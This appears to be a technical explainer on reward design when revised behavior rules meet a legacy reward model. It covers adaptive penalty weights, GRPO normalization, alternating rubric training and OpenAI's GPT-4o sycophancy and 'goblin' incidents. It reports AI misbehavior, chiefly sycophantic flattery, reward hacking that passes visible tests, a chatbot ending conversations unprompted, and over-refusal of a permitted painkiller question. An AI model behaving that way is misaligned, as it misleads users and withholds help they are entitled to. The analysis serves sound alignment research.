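A retrained or replacement reward model may produce scores with a different scale or zero point, even if it ranks every response in the same order as the old one. The last two columns below show the effect of tripling all the old scores or lowering them all by 2.

| Formula | Winner with the original scores | Old scores tripled | Old scores lowered by 2 |
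|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, rule weight 4 | Careful answer | Hedged response | Careful answer |
| Sum after separate normalization | Hedged response | Hedged response | Hedged response |
| Gate, prompt tagged | Careful answer | Careful answer | Careful answer |
| Gate, prompt not tagged | Hedged response | Hedged response | Hedged response |
| Product | Careful answer | Hedged response | Hedged response |
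| Ranking within pass and fail classes | Careful answer | Careful answer | Careful answer |

Multiplying is the most fragile method here because it needs scores with a meaningful zero. OpenAI's safety and helpfulness scores have one, but scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons don't. Subtracting 2 from the old scores gives the hedged response a product of 0.23 and the careful answer 0.12, even though the difference between their old scores stays the same.

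The careful answer wins all three times under both the tagged gate and ranking within classes. The tagged gate ignores the old scores, even when they could separate a clear answer from a muddled one. Ranking within classes uses the order of the old scores but discards the size of the differences. If only two answers pass, their rewards will differ by 0.1 whether their old scores differ by 5 or by 0.01, so the model may learn from a difference that is only noise.

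## Shifting weights and oscillation during training

If the weights on the two signals, the reference model and the reward scale all stay fixed, training has a single target for each prompt, so behavior shouldn't keep swinging between refusing and answering. It can swing if the rule's weight changes during training, if the developer alternates between training on one signal and the other, or if the training algorithm rescales the scores in every batch.

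None of the studies below measured a swing between a legacy reward model and a revised rule. Mu and colleagues report averages over late checkpoints, which can't show whether behavior moved back and forth or just fluctuated randomly. The clearest measurements of oscillation come from simulated robots. For language models, researchers have mostly reported final scores, so this section's step-by-step figures for the painkiller question are calculated rather than observed.

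### A weight that reacts to violations

Instead of choosing a rule weight, a developer can choose how often the model may break the rule and let the weight adjust itself. The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and the usual update after each round of training is

new weight = max(0, old weight + K × (violation rate − limit)).

K sets how fast the weight reacts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint, which rises while violations exceed the limit and can fall once they are safely below it.

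Suppose the painkiller assistant starts out refusing 80 percent of the time, and its developer tolerates refusals 20 percent of the time. With the old margin and KL penalty unchanged, the required weight is about 3.4. Assume the weight starts at 2 and each round of training moves the model's log-odds of refusing halfway to the optimum for the current weight.

With K at 10, the first update raises the weight to 2 + 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 8, and refusals drop to 1 percent. The weight is now more than twice what it needs to be, but it can fall by at most 2 per update because refusals can't be more than 20 points below the limit. The model almost never refuses while the weight falls to 6.1 and then 4.1.

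The fourth update sets the weight to 2.3, which is too low. The model's behavior lags behind the weight, so refusals are still only 15 percent after that round. The fifth update therefore lowers the weight again, to 1.8. Refusals then jump to 51 percent, and the sixth update raises the weight to 4.9.

| Update | Weight, K = 10 | Refusals, K = 10 | Refusals, K = 2 | Refusals, K = 2 with an extra term |
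|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1% | 55% | 27% |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.3% | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1% | 14% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 51% | 12% | 20% |
| 6 | 4.9 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

If training continues with K at 10, the swings shrink and the weight settles near 3.4. With K at 2, the overshoot is only mild, but refusals stay above the limit for longer. The last column adds a second term to the weight, equal to twice the amount by which refusals currently exceed the limit. The weight then rises quickly while refusals are far too common, and most of the increase disappears as soon as they aren't.

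#### What the robot experiments measured

The extra term comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They trained simulated robots to reach goals and used a multiplier to limit how often the robots touched hazards. With the usual update to the multiplier, the number of contacts overshot the limit or oscillated in most of the test environments.

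The researchers explain this with control theory. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier grows while violations exceed the limit, so it peaks when they fall back to the limit, and by then it is too high. It then falls while violations are below the limit, and is lowest when they rise back to it. The multiplier and the violations therefore oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and the robots' training curves showed this pattern.

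Stooke and colleagues added one term for the current excess and another for how fast violations are rising, making a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller. The first addition damped most of the oscillations, and the second prevented overshoot by reacting before violations reached the limit.

A larger K can reduce the swings or worsen them. In the robot experiments, raising K made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robots earned less reward. The painkiller example with K at 10 resembles the high-K case, because the weight changes by several points while the model moves only halfway to its new target.

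The scale of the old scores also matters. When the researchers multiplied the robots' rewards by ten, training behaved as if they had divided the controller's settings by ten. If a developer switches to a reward model with larger margins, the rule weight may therefore react too slowly, even if K stays the same. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the constraint's part of each update to match the size of the reward's part. Training was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

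#### Adaptive weights in language models

In 2023, researchers began using the same multiplier to train chat models. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied it to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with one network scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, gave a fuller account. After three rounds of collecting comparisons and training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent, and human evaluators also rated the model much more helpful.

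To test whether the changing weight helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the adaptive method still beat them on both in GPT-4's evaluation. Both scoring networks learned from new comparisons, which annotators had labeled separately for helpfulness and harm, so neither was out of date.

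The researchers say that the multiplier shrinks once the model meets the limit, and that this avoids making the model safer than necessary. They don't report any oscillation. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that the method is more unstable than ordinary RLHF because it adjusts the model and the multiplier at the same time, but doesn't measure the instability.

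Lag is better documented. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented an earlier constrained method that keeps its multipliers between −1 and 1 with a tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near both ends. Multipliers near either end were slow to move away, so they stayed high too long after the model met the constraint and low too long after it stopped meeting it. The researchers replaced the curve with a simple cutoff at −1 and 1.

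Other versions may have lags that nobody has measured. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as input, estimates the current level of harm from a moving average, so the estimate trails behind the model's behavior. It also updates the logarithm of the multiplier by an amount proportional to the multiplier. If the learning rate times the excess harm is 0.1, a multiplier of 2 rises by 0.44 in one update, but a multiplier of 0.2 rises by only 0.004. A long stretch of good behavior shrinks the multiplier, so it could then be very slow to respond to new violations.

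Two recent papers propose ways to make this kind of training more predictable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but changes the updates so that the final model approaches the solution. With some older methods, a guarantee may cover only the average of the models produced during training, which is of little use to a developer who has to release one of them.

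Even a perfectly steady multiplier may not overrule an old reward model on every prompt, because the same multiplier applies to all prompts while the old reward margins vary between them. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but they limited the average harm because a guarantee for every response is hard to achieve. Under a 20 percent limit, the painkiller assistant could answer most questions reliably and still refuse nearly every time on the fifth of prompts where the old reward model scores refusal furthest above answering.

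### Training on one signal at a time

A developer can also avoid choosing weights by training on different criteria in turn. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with physicians' checklists for medical questions. They sorted the criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The model trained on one group for a full pass through the data before moving on to the next. For comparison, they trained other models on the weighted average of all the criteria, with the same number of updates.

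| Model size | Trained on the average | Trained on groups in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. Taking turns also cut the time per training step by about half, because the grader had fewer criteria to check. The gains are small, and their uncertainty is unclear because the paper describes the standard errors as 0.08 to 0.18 points but then gives 1.67 for the largest model. If 1.67 is right and refers to percentage points, that model's gain of 2.6 points could be chance.

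Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the spread of the rewards. When they scored 16 responses per prompt, the average reward had a variance of 0.10, while each group's own reward had a variance between 0.16 and 0.20. They argue that averaging blurs the difference between strong and mediocre responses. But their training algorithm divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. Averaging can therefore hurt only in some other way, for example by letting success on easy criteria offset failure on a hard one.

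#### Order and forgetting

The order of the groups affected the result, as expected if later training partly undid what the model had learned earlier. Lan and colleagues searched for a good order by briefly training copies of the model on each group, then using the group that gave the best result for the next full phase. Using 30 percent of the data for these trials raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five random fixed orders. Over 15 phases, the search chose every group three times, although it was free to repeat or skip groups, so the gain came from the order and not from giving some criteria more training.

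Forgetting is one possible reason, but the researchers didn't report how each group's score changed during the other phases. An early phase might also make a later one easier, which would affect the result even if nothing were forgotten. All the criteria describe a good medical answer, and Lan and colleagues assume that the group scores are positively correlated.

Opposed signals would behave differently. In the painkiller example with a rule weight of 3, the last phase decides almost everything if each phase runs to completion. Shorter phases reduce the swing without ending it:

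| How far each phase moves the log-odds toward its optimum | Answers after an old-reward phase | Answers after a rule phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way | 34% | 47% |
| Halfway | 11% | 78% |
| All the way | 0.5% | 99% |

Unlike the multiplier's swings in the earlier example, these cycles don't die out, because the reward keeps changing. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary checkpoint could get either behavior.

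#### Random changes at every step

Changing the reward very often can be harmless, or even useful, if the changes average out. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removed a random 30 or 50 percent of a checklist's criteria from the reward at each training step. It scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stayed fair.

Dropout, which leaves out some of the grading criteria at each training step, is meant to stop models from learning shortcuts that satisfy a fixed checklist. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions without dropout, its scores from the training grader kept rising, but its scores from a stronger grader on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points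 with half the criteria left out at each step.

Here, quality according to the stronger grader rose and then fell, even though the checklist and its weights were fixed and the training reward kept rising. This pattern can look like the start of an oscillation, so a developer who sees a behavior improve and then get worse should check whether the training reward also fell before blaming a shifting weight.

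Yang and colleagues didn't combine the checklist with a separate reward model. In a hybrid reward, randomly removing the revised rule would leave the old reward model with nothing to offset it on those steps. At a 50 percent dropout rate, the rule term would average about half its assigned weight, which could be too little to outweigh the old reward model's margin.

### When the rule no longer separates responses

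The influence of a reward can also change while its written weight stays the same. Lan and Yang and their colleagues both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares them with each other. Each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

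Suppose the painkiller assistant trains with a rule weight of 4 and groups of eight responses. Early on, a group contains seven refusals and one careful answer. Later, once the model has learned the rule, all eight responses state the limit. One also tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and the old reward model scores that response 0.1 higher than the others.

| Stage | Seven responses | One response | Reward gap | Advantage of the one |
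|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Refusals, total reward 2 | Careful answer, total reward 4 | 2 | +2.65 |
| Late | Careful answers, total reward 4 | Careful answer with extra advice, total reward 4.1 | 0.1 | +2.65 |

The other seven responses have an advantage of −0.38 in both cases. When one response out of eight scores higher than the rest and the other seven tie, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, whatever the size of the gap. A 0.1-point difference from an old preference therefore produces as strong an update as the rule did when the model was still learning to answer at all. Raising the rule weight from 4 to 40 wouldn't help, because all eight responses late in training get the same rule score.

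The KL penalty also becomes relatively weaker, because GRPO subtracts it separately and doesn't divide it by the standard deviation. That division multiplies reward differences by about 1.5 in the early group and by about 30 in the late group, where the standard deviation is only 0.033. The penalty stays the same size, so it does much less to restrain the old reward model's small preference.

The model may then become more cautious while still following the rule. If it eventually produces a response that leaves out the limit, the rule term scores the responses differently again, and that response gets a strongly negative advantage. Behavior could hover around the point where responses barely pass. None of the studies here tracked this, but a developer could look for it by checking how often all the responses in a group get the same rule score.

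Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid the magnification. The extra advice would then have an advantage of about 0.09, compared with 1.75 for the early careful answer.

Normalizing the two rewards separately within each group wouldn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 method, GDPO, that does this. In the late group, the rule scores are identical and contribute nothing, so the old score again produces an advantage of 2.65. In the early group, the two rewards cancel at equal weights, as in the earlier example of a normalized sum. Doubling the rule's weight would fix the early group but not the late one.

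#### Criteria with unequal gaps

A rule's influence also depends on how sharply the grader distinguishes responses that follow it from those that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score on responses that satisfy it and its average score on responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by its gain.

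The gains were measured with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, which scored each criterion by the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The average gain was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Equal written weights would therefore give some criteria several times the influence of others. Converting the scores to probabilities made the gains smaller, but their standard deviation was still half the average.

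To correct for unequal gains, Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that its gain was 1, and the rankings mostly got worse. This was despite using the correct labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. With raw scores, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise on that criterion, much as GRPO magnifies small differences in a group whose responses all follow the rule.

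One method limits how much any one criterion can contribute by finding a typical low and high score in each group and clipping scores outside that range. GRPO training with clipped scores raised a small model's result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for training on raw scores. The experiment did not involve a legacy reward model, and the results cover only the final models, not how their behavior changed during training.

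A gain can shrink during training because the model's failures become harder to recognize. Suppose the painkiller grader scores careful answers 0.95. Early failures are plain refusals, which it scores 0.02. At a rule weight of 4, the rule term favors the careful answer by 3.7 points, more than the old reward model's margin of 2 for the refusal. Later failures are hedged responses, which the grader scores 0.6. The rule term now favors the careful answer by only 1.4 points, less than the old reward model's margin of 1.5 for the hedged response, so the same weight that eliminated refusals would now reward hedging.

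### Two conflicting rules in a word game

In the Korean word-chain game, each player must say a noun that starts with the last syllable of the previous word. Korean avoids certain sounds at the start of a word, so the initial-sound rule lets players change that syllable, and they often have to. After a word ending in *ryeok*, for example, *ryeokryang* isn't a dictionary noun, but *yeokryang* is.

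In *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR*, Rho (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play the word-chain game using programmed rewards. The first version gave 1 point for matching the syllable and another if the matching word was also a noun. The model learned to copy the syllable but didn't learn the exception. All four responses in each group copied the syllable and got the same reward, so the training algorithm had nothing to learn from. Changing the sizes of the rewards didn't help.

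The first reward also favored the wrong form in the exception. *Yeokryang* would earn nothing because its first syllable is changed, while the nonexistent *ryeokryang* would earn 1 point. This resembles a legacy reward that favors the wrong response, except that the rewards came from fixed rules rather than people's preferences.

Rho then changed the reward so that applying the exception earned full credit where it was possible. This removed the incentive to copy, but the model still made about as many initial-sound errors as before until around step 2,000 of 4,000. A correct reward has no effect until the model produces a response that earns it. If the model applied the exception once in a hundred responses, only about 4 percent of groups of four would contain a response that applied it.

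The model learned the exception much faster with a two-stage curriculum, training first only on words where the exception applied and then on the full set. Rho also increased the share of examples that called for the exception. The model then lasted more turns in games against a dictionary program.

The curriculum also caused a temporary rise in violations of the basic rule, because during the first stage the model gave exception-style answers to words that didn't call for them. Violations fell sharply once training included ordinary words again. A developer who introduces a revised rule by training only on the prompts it covers might see a similar rise in errors on other prompts, and would need to return to a full mix of prompts before judging the result.

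A later fix for another mistake may also have had a side effect. The model often started its answer with a syllable from the middle of the previous word, and a 0.5-point penalty roughly halved that error. Other violations of the basic rule rose slightly at the same time, although Rho doesn't claim that the penalty caused the rise.

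## Two OpenAI incidents: GPT-4o's flattery and the spread of creature metaphors

OpenAI has described two incidents in which reward signals changed ChatGPT in ways the company hadn't intended. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, made it flatter users. From late 2025, newer models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them.

A developer who revises behavior rules also adds some reward signals and removes others, and these two incidents show how each step can go wrong. However, neither incident involved a new rule conflicting with an old reward model. With GPT-4o, the older signal upheld the written rules, and a newer one, based on users' reactions, worked against it. The goblin metaphors came from a reward for an optional personality, and OpenAI's account mentions no instruction about creatures until the habit had already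 spread.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

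OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written behavior rules, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It published no weights and didn't say what the primary signal was.

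Other accounts differ on how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the post, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models the Model Spec, so it isn't clear how much of the signal was new. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that staff traced the problem solely to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts quantifies how much the ratings contributed.

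### How acceptable changes add up

OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how changes can look beneficial separately but go badly wrong when combined.

A user mockingly asked the updated GPT-4o about a café that serves soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank or a flattering response when a user asks whether to open such a café. The primary reward scores the frank response 1 point higher, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.25. Suppose also that three changes to training each move the balance 0.4 points toward flattery.

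| Changes included | Frank response's lead | Flattering responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 31% |
| All three | −0.2 | 69% |

Each change alone raises flattery by about 6 percentage points, which a developer might accept in return for some other benefit. Adding those three increases would give a rate of about 21 percent for the full update. The actual rate is more than three times that, because the shifts add up in log-odds, and the same shift changes the percentage much more near 50 percent than near zero.

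The changes don't all have to involve the reward. Fresher training data could make the starting model more likely to flatter, and a fivefold increase in the odds of flattery would have the same effect here as a 0.4-point change in the reward. OpenAI says that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

In every row, the primary signal still gives the frank response a 1-point advantage. Its weight hasn't changed, but the other response now has 1.2 points in its favor. A reward term's influence depends on the other terms, so adding a signal can weaken existing ones even if their weights stay the same. If the developer also rescales the weights to add up to one, the primary signal's contribution shrinks even on prompts where the new signal scores both responses equally.

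### A similar case with published weights

Meta ran a comparable experiment on its own chatbot and reported how it weighted the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a heart emoji. They added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and held the weights of those two at 0.7 and 0.3.

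| Weight on heart reactions | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness weight stayed the same, but the helpfulness score fell further as the new reward grew. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions.

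Han and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to the total amount of optimization being fixed, so that more optimization for one reward leaves less for the others. Direct opposition doesn't seem to be the cause, because they generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. Each reward also had its own prompts, so the three competed to change the same model without scoring the same responses. OpenAI hasn't said whether its signals competed in this way or, as in the café example, gave conflicting scores to the same response.

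The heart reward model had also learned to favor goodbyes, because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the heart reward's weight at 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. The reward model also tended to penalize proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to offset the problem. OpenAI thinks the same arrangement, in which one signal had to offset the faults of another, failed in GPT-4o.

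### Why testing didn't stop the release

Testing the changes separately is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before launch. The combined update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and it did well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version later released, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

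None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test couldn't fill this gap because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well on both. Meta's results show the same weakness, since a developer choosing among its three versions by heart reactions alone would have released the one that kept saying goodbye.

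Expert testers noticed a problem, but accounts differ on what they reported. OpenAI says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that, according to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results recorded only general unease. But if the newspaper's sources are right, some staff had identified the fault before the release. OpenAI released the model because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

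### What the rollback restored

Returning to an earlier model removes what the model learned from the latest update, but nothing it learned before. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. The April changes therefore can't account for all the flattery. OpenAI didn't choose an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

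For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a new reward signal during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score in offline tests fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

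### A reward for one personality

The second incident began with the launch of GPT-5.1. In November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes examples from users, such as the remark that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

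The words were most common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then took responses its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but a small difference may have been enough. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a response by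 about seven.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it computed this reward. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but a grader that checks whether a response sounds playful could have had the same effect if it counted mentions of goblins as playful. So explicit criteria can reward something nobody intended, just as comparisons can.

### Spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, however, creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it.

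One would expect this if training had multiplied the odds of such words by about the same factor everywhere. Suppose the share of responses that mention a goblin rises from 2 to 10 percent under the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.02 to 0.1 percent elsewhere. The second rate is much lower, but it applies to 97.5 percent of traffic. More than a quarter of all responses that mention a goblin would then go to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

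In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in two small open models, with goblin mentions as one of four test behaviors. They taught the behaviors to copies of each model under 15 different system prompts, then measured how much more common each behavior was under the prompt used in training than under the others. Behaviors tended to spread widely when the training prompt left the model's internal state close to that of its usual assistant character, and to spread less as the distance from that state grew. The correlation between this distance and the difference in how common the behavior was under the training prompt and the others was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

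Earlier training also affected the gap. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins only under particular prompts, the gap averaged 63.5 percentage points. When they first taught the same habit with no system prompt, it was only 4.8 points. Much of that drop is expected because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary answers. But the gap also shrank when the first round taught a different behavior, which suggests that training under the default prompt makes later habits spread more easily.

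These goblin experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas OpenAI used a reward. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, the researchers added a KL penalty that kept the model close to a reference character. Reward hacking in this test meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. With the penalty, it fell from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. They didn't try the penalty on a reward that favors a verbal habit.

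### From rewarded answers to training data

The Nerdy reward also had an indirect effect, because developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain a verbal tic and the tic becomes more common in the model's output. Some of that output is then used for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples, so the next model starts out with the tic.

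Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.2 percent of its responses, and the reward multiplies the odds by five, raising the rate to about 1 percent. The developer then trains a second model on these responses, and it mentions goblins at the same rate. If the reward is still in place, reinforcement learning raises the second model's rate to nearly 5 percent. If the developer has removed the reward, the rate stays at about 1 percent, which is five times the original rate.

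Nothing in the second model's training lowers the rate again. The KL penalty helps preserve the habit, because the reference model usually has it too. To return to 0.2 percent, the developer would need to penalize goblins by about 0.8 points in the reward, with β at 0.5, or filter out about 80 percent of the examples containing them.

GPT-5.5 shows the same problem in practice. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4's responses declined. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, the model used these words more often than GPT-5.4 had.

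Removing a reward prevents further learning from it, but the habits it produced remain in the model and in any data the model has written. The same would apply to a legacy reward model. If a developer replaces a reward model that favored refusals but keeps using demonstrations written by a model trained with it, the new model will start with the same tendency to refuse.

GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from the fine-tuning examples, from the Nerdy reward if that was still active early in its training, or from both. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show which. Training one copy without the examples and another without the reward would help to answer this.

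Filtering is also difficult because a developer has to know what to look for. OpenAI's investigation began with the words "goblin" and "gremlin" and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, all of which a filter for the first two words would have missed. Filtering out every animal would have removed legitimate examples, including most of those that mentioned frogs. The company also warns that output containing these creatures can enter preference data. If people happened to prefer those responses, a new reward model could learn the old preference after the original reward was gone.

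### Suppressing the habit with a prompt

It was too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5's training, so OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appears twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

OpenAI had used the same kind of stopgap for GPT-4o, and says that system prompts affect a model's responses less than further training does. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference in a more serious case by training a small model to accept harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the model accepted all of them. A prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26 percent, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

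For users who missed the goblins, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

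## Repairing, bypassing or retraining the old reward model

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because it knew which words to search for. A developer with an outdated reward model has no such keywords. Reward terms for the new rules can outweigh the old model's preferences, but they don't remove them. To address those preferences directly, the developer can correct the comparisons the reward model was trained on, leave its scores out of the reward, or train a replacement. Choosing among these options requires finding out what the old reward model favors.

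### Finding the conflict

A developer who suspects a particular conflict can easily test for it by writing pairs of responses that the revised rules clearly rank, scoring them with the old reward model, and looking at the margins between the scores. This won't reveal a preference that nobody thought to test.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method for finding such preferences. Their system, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), trains a language model to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria that reproduces a reward model's choices. A separate judge, a reasoning model that stays fixed, reads the rubric and two responses and estimates how likely the first is to be the better one. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimizes

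average of KL(reward model's preference, judge's preference given the rubric)

over many pairs. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics with high agreement more probable, and after each round ARGO rewrites the rubric writer's instructions in light of earlier attempts.

The KL measure gives the most weight to the legacy reward model's strong preferences. On the painkiller question, that model gives the refusal an 88 percent chance of beating the careful answer. The KL value is 0 for a judge that also estimates 88 percent, 0.19 for one that estimates 60 percent, and 1.51 for one that estimates 12 percent. If the reward model had favored the refusal by only 55 to 45, the value for a judge that reversed those odds would be just 0.02. The search therefore concentrates on large margins, which are also the hardest to overcome with rule terms.

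The researchers applied ARGO to two chat reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and its rubric described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored responses that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise rather than questioning it. The other had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. Its rubric favored direct answers and short refusals, and penalized invented details and false claims of actions such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not fully explain the difference between the rubrics.

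A third reward model compared web pages on appearance. Its rubric ranked layout and typography above working features, and in one example the reward model chose a page with broken buttons.

Suppose the revised rules tell the model to correct users' mistakes. The ordinary users' rubric can be used to show where the old reward model conflicts with this rule. The rubric doesn't mention any topic, so it is useful for a general trait such as flattery.

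The rubric is only an approximation, though. For the ordinary users' data, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76 percent accuracy on held-out pairs, versus about 64 percent for rubrics trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. They don't specify in the post which labels they used to measure each accuracy. If they used the reward model's labels for both, the rubrics trained on those labels had a built-in advantage.

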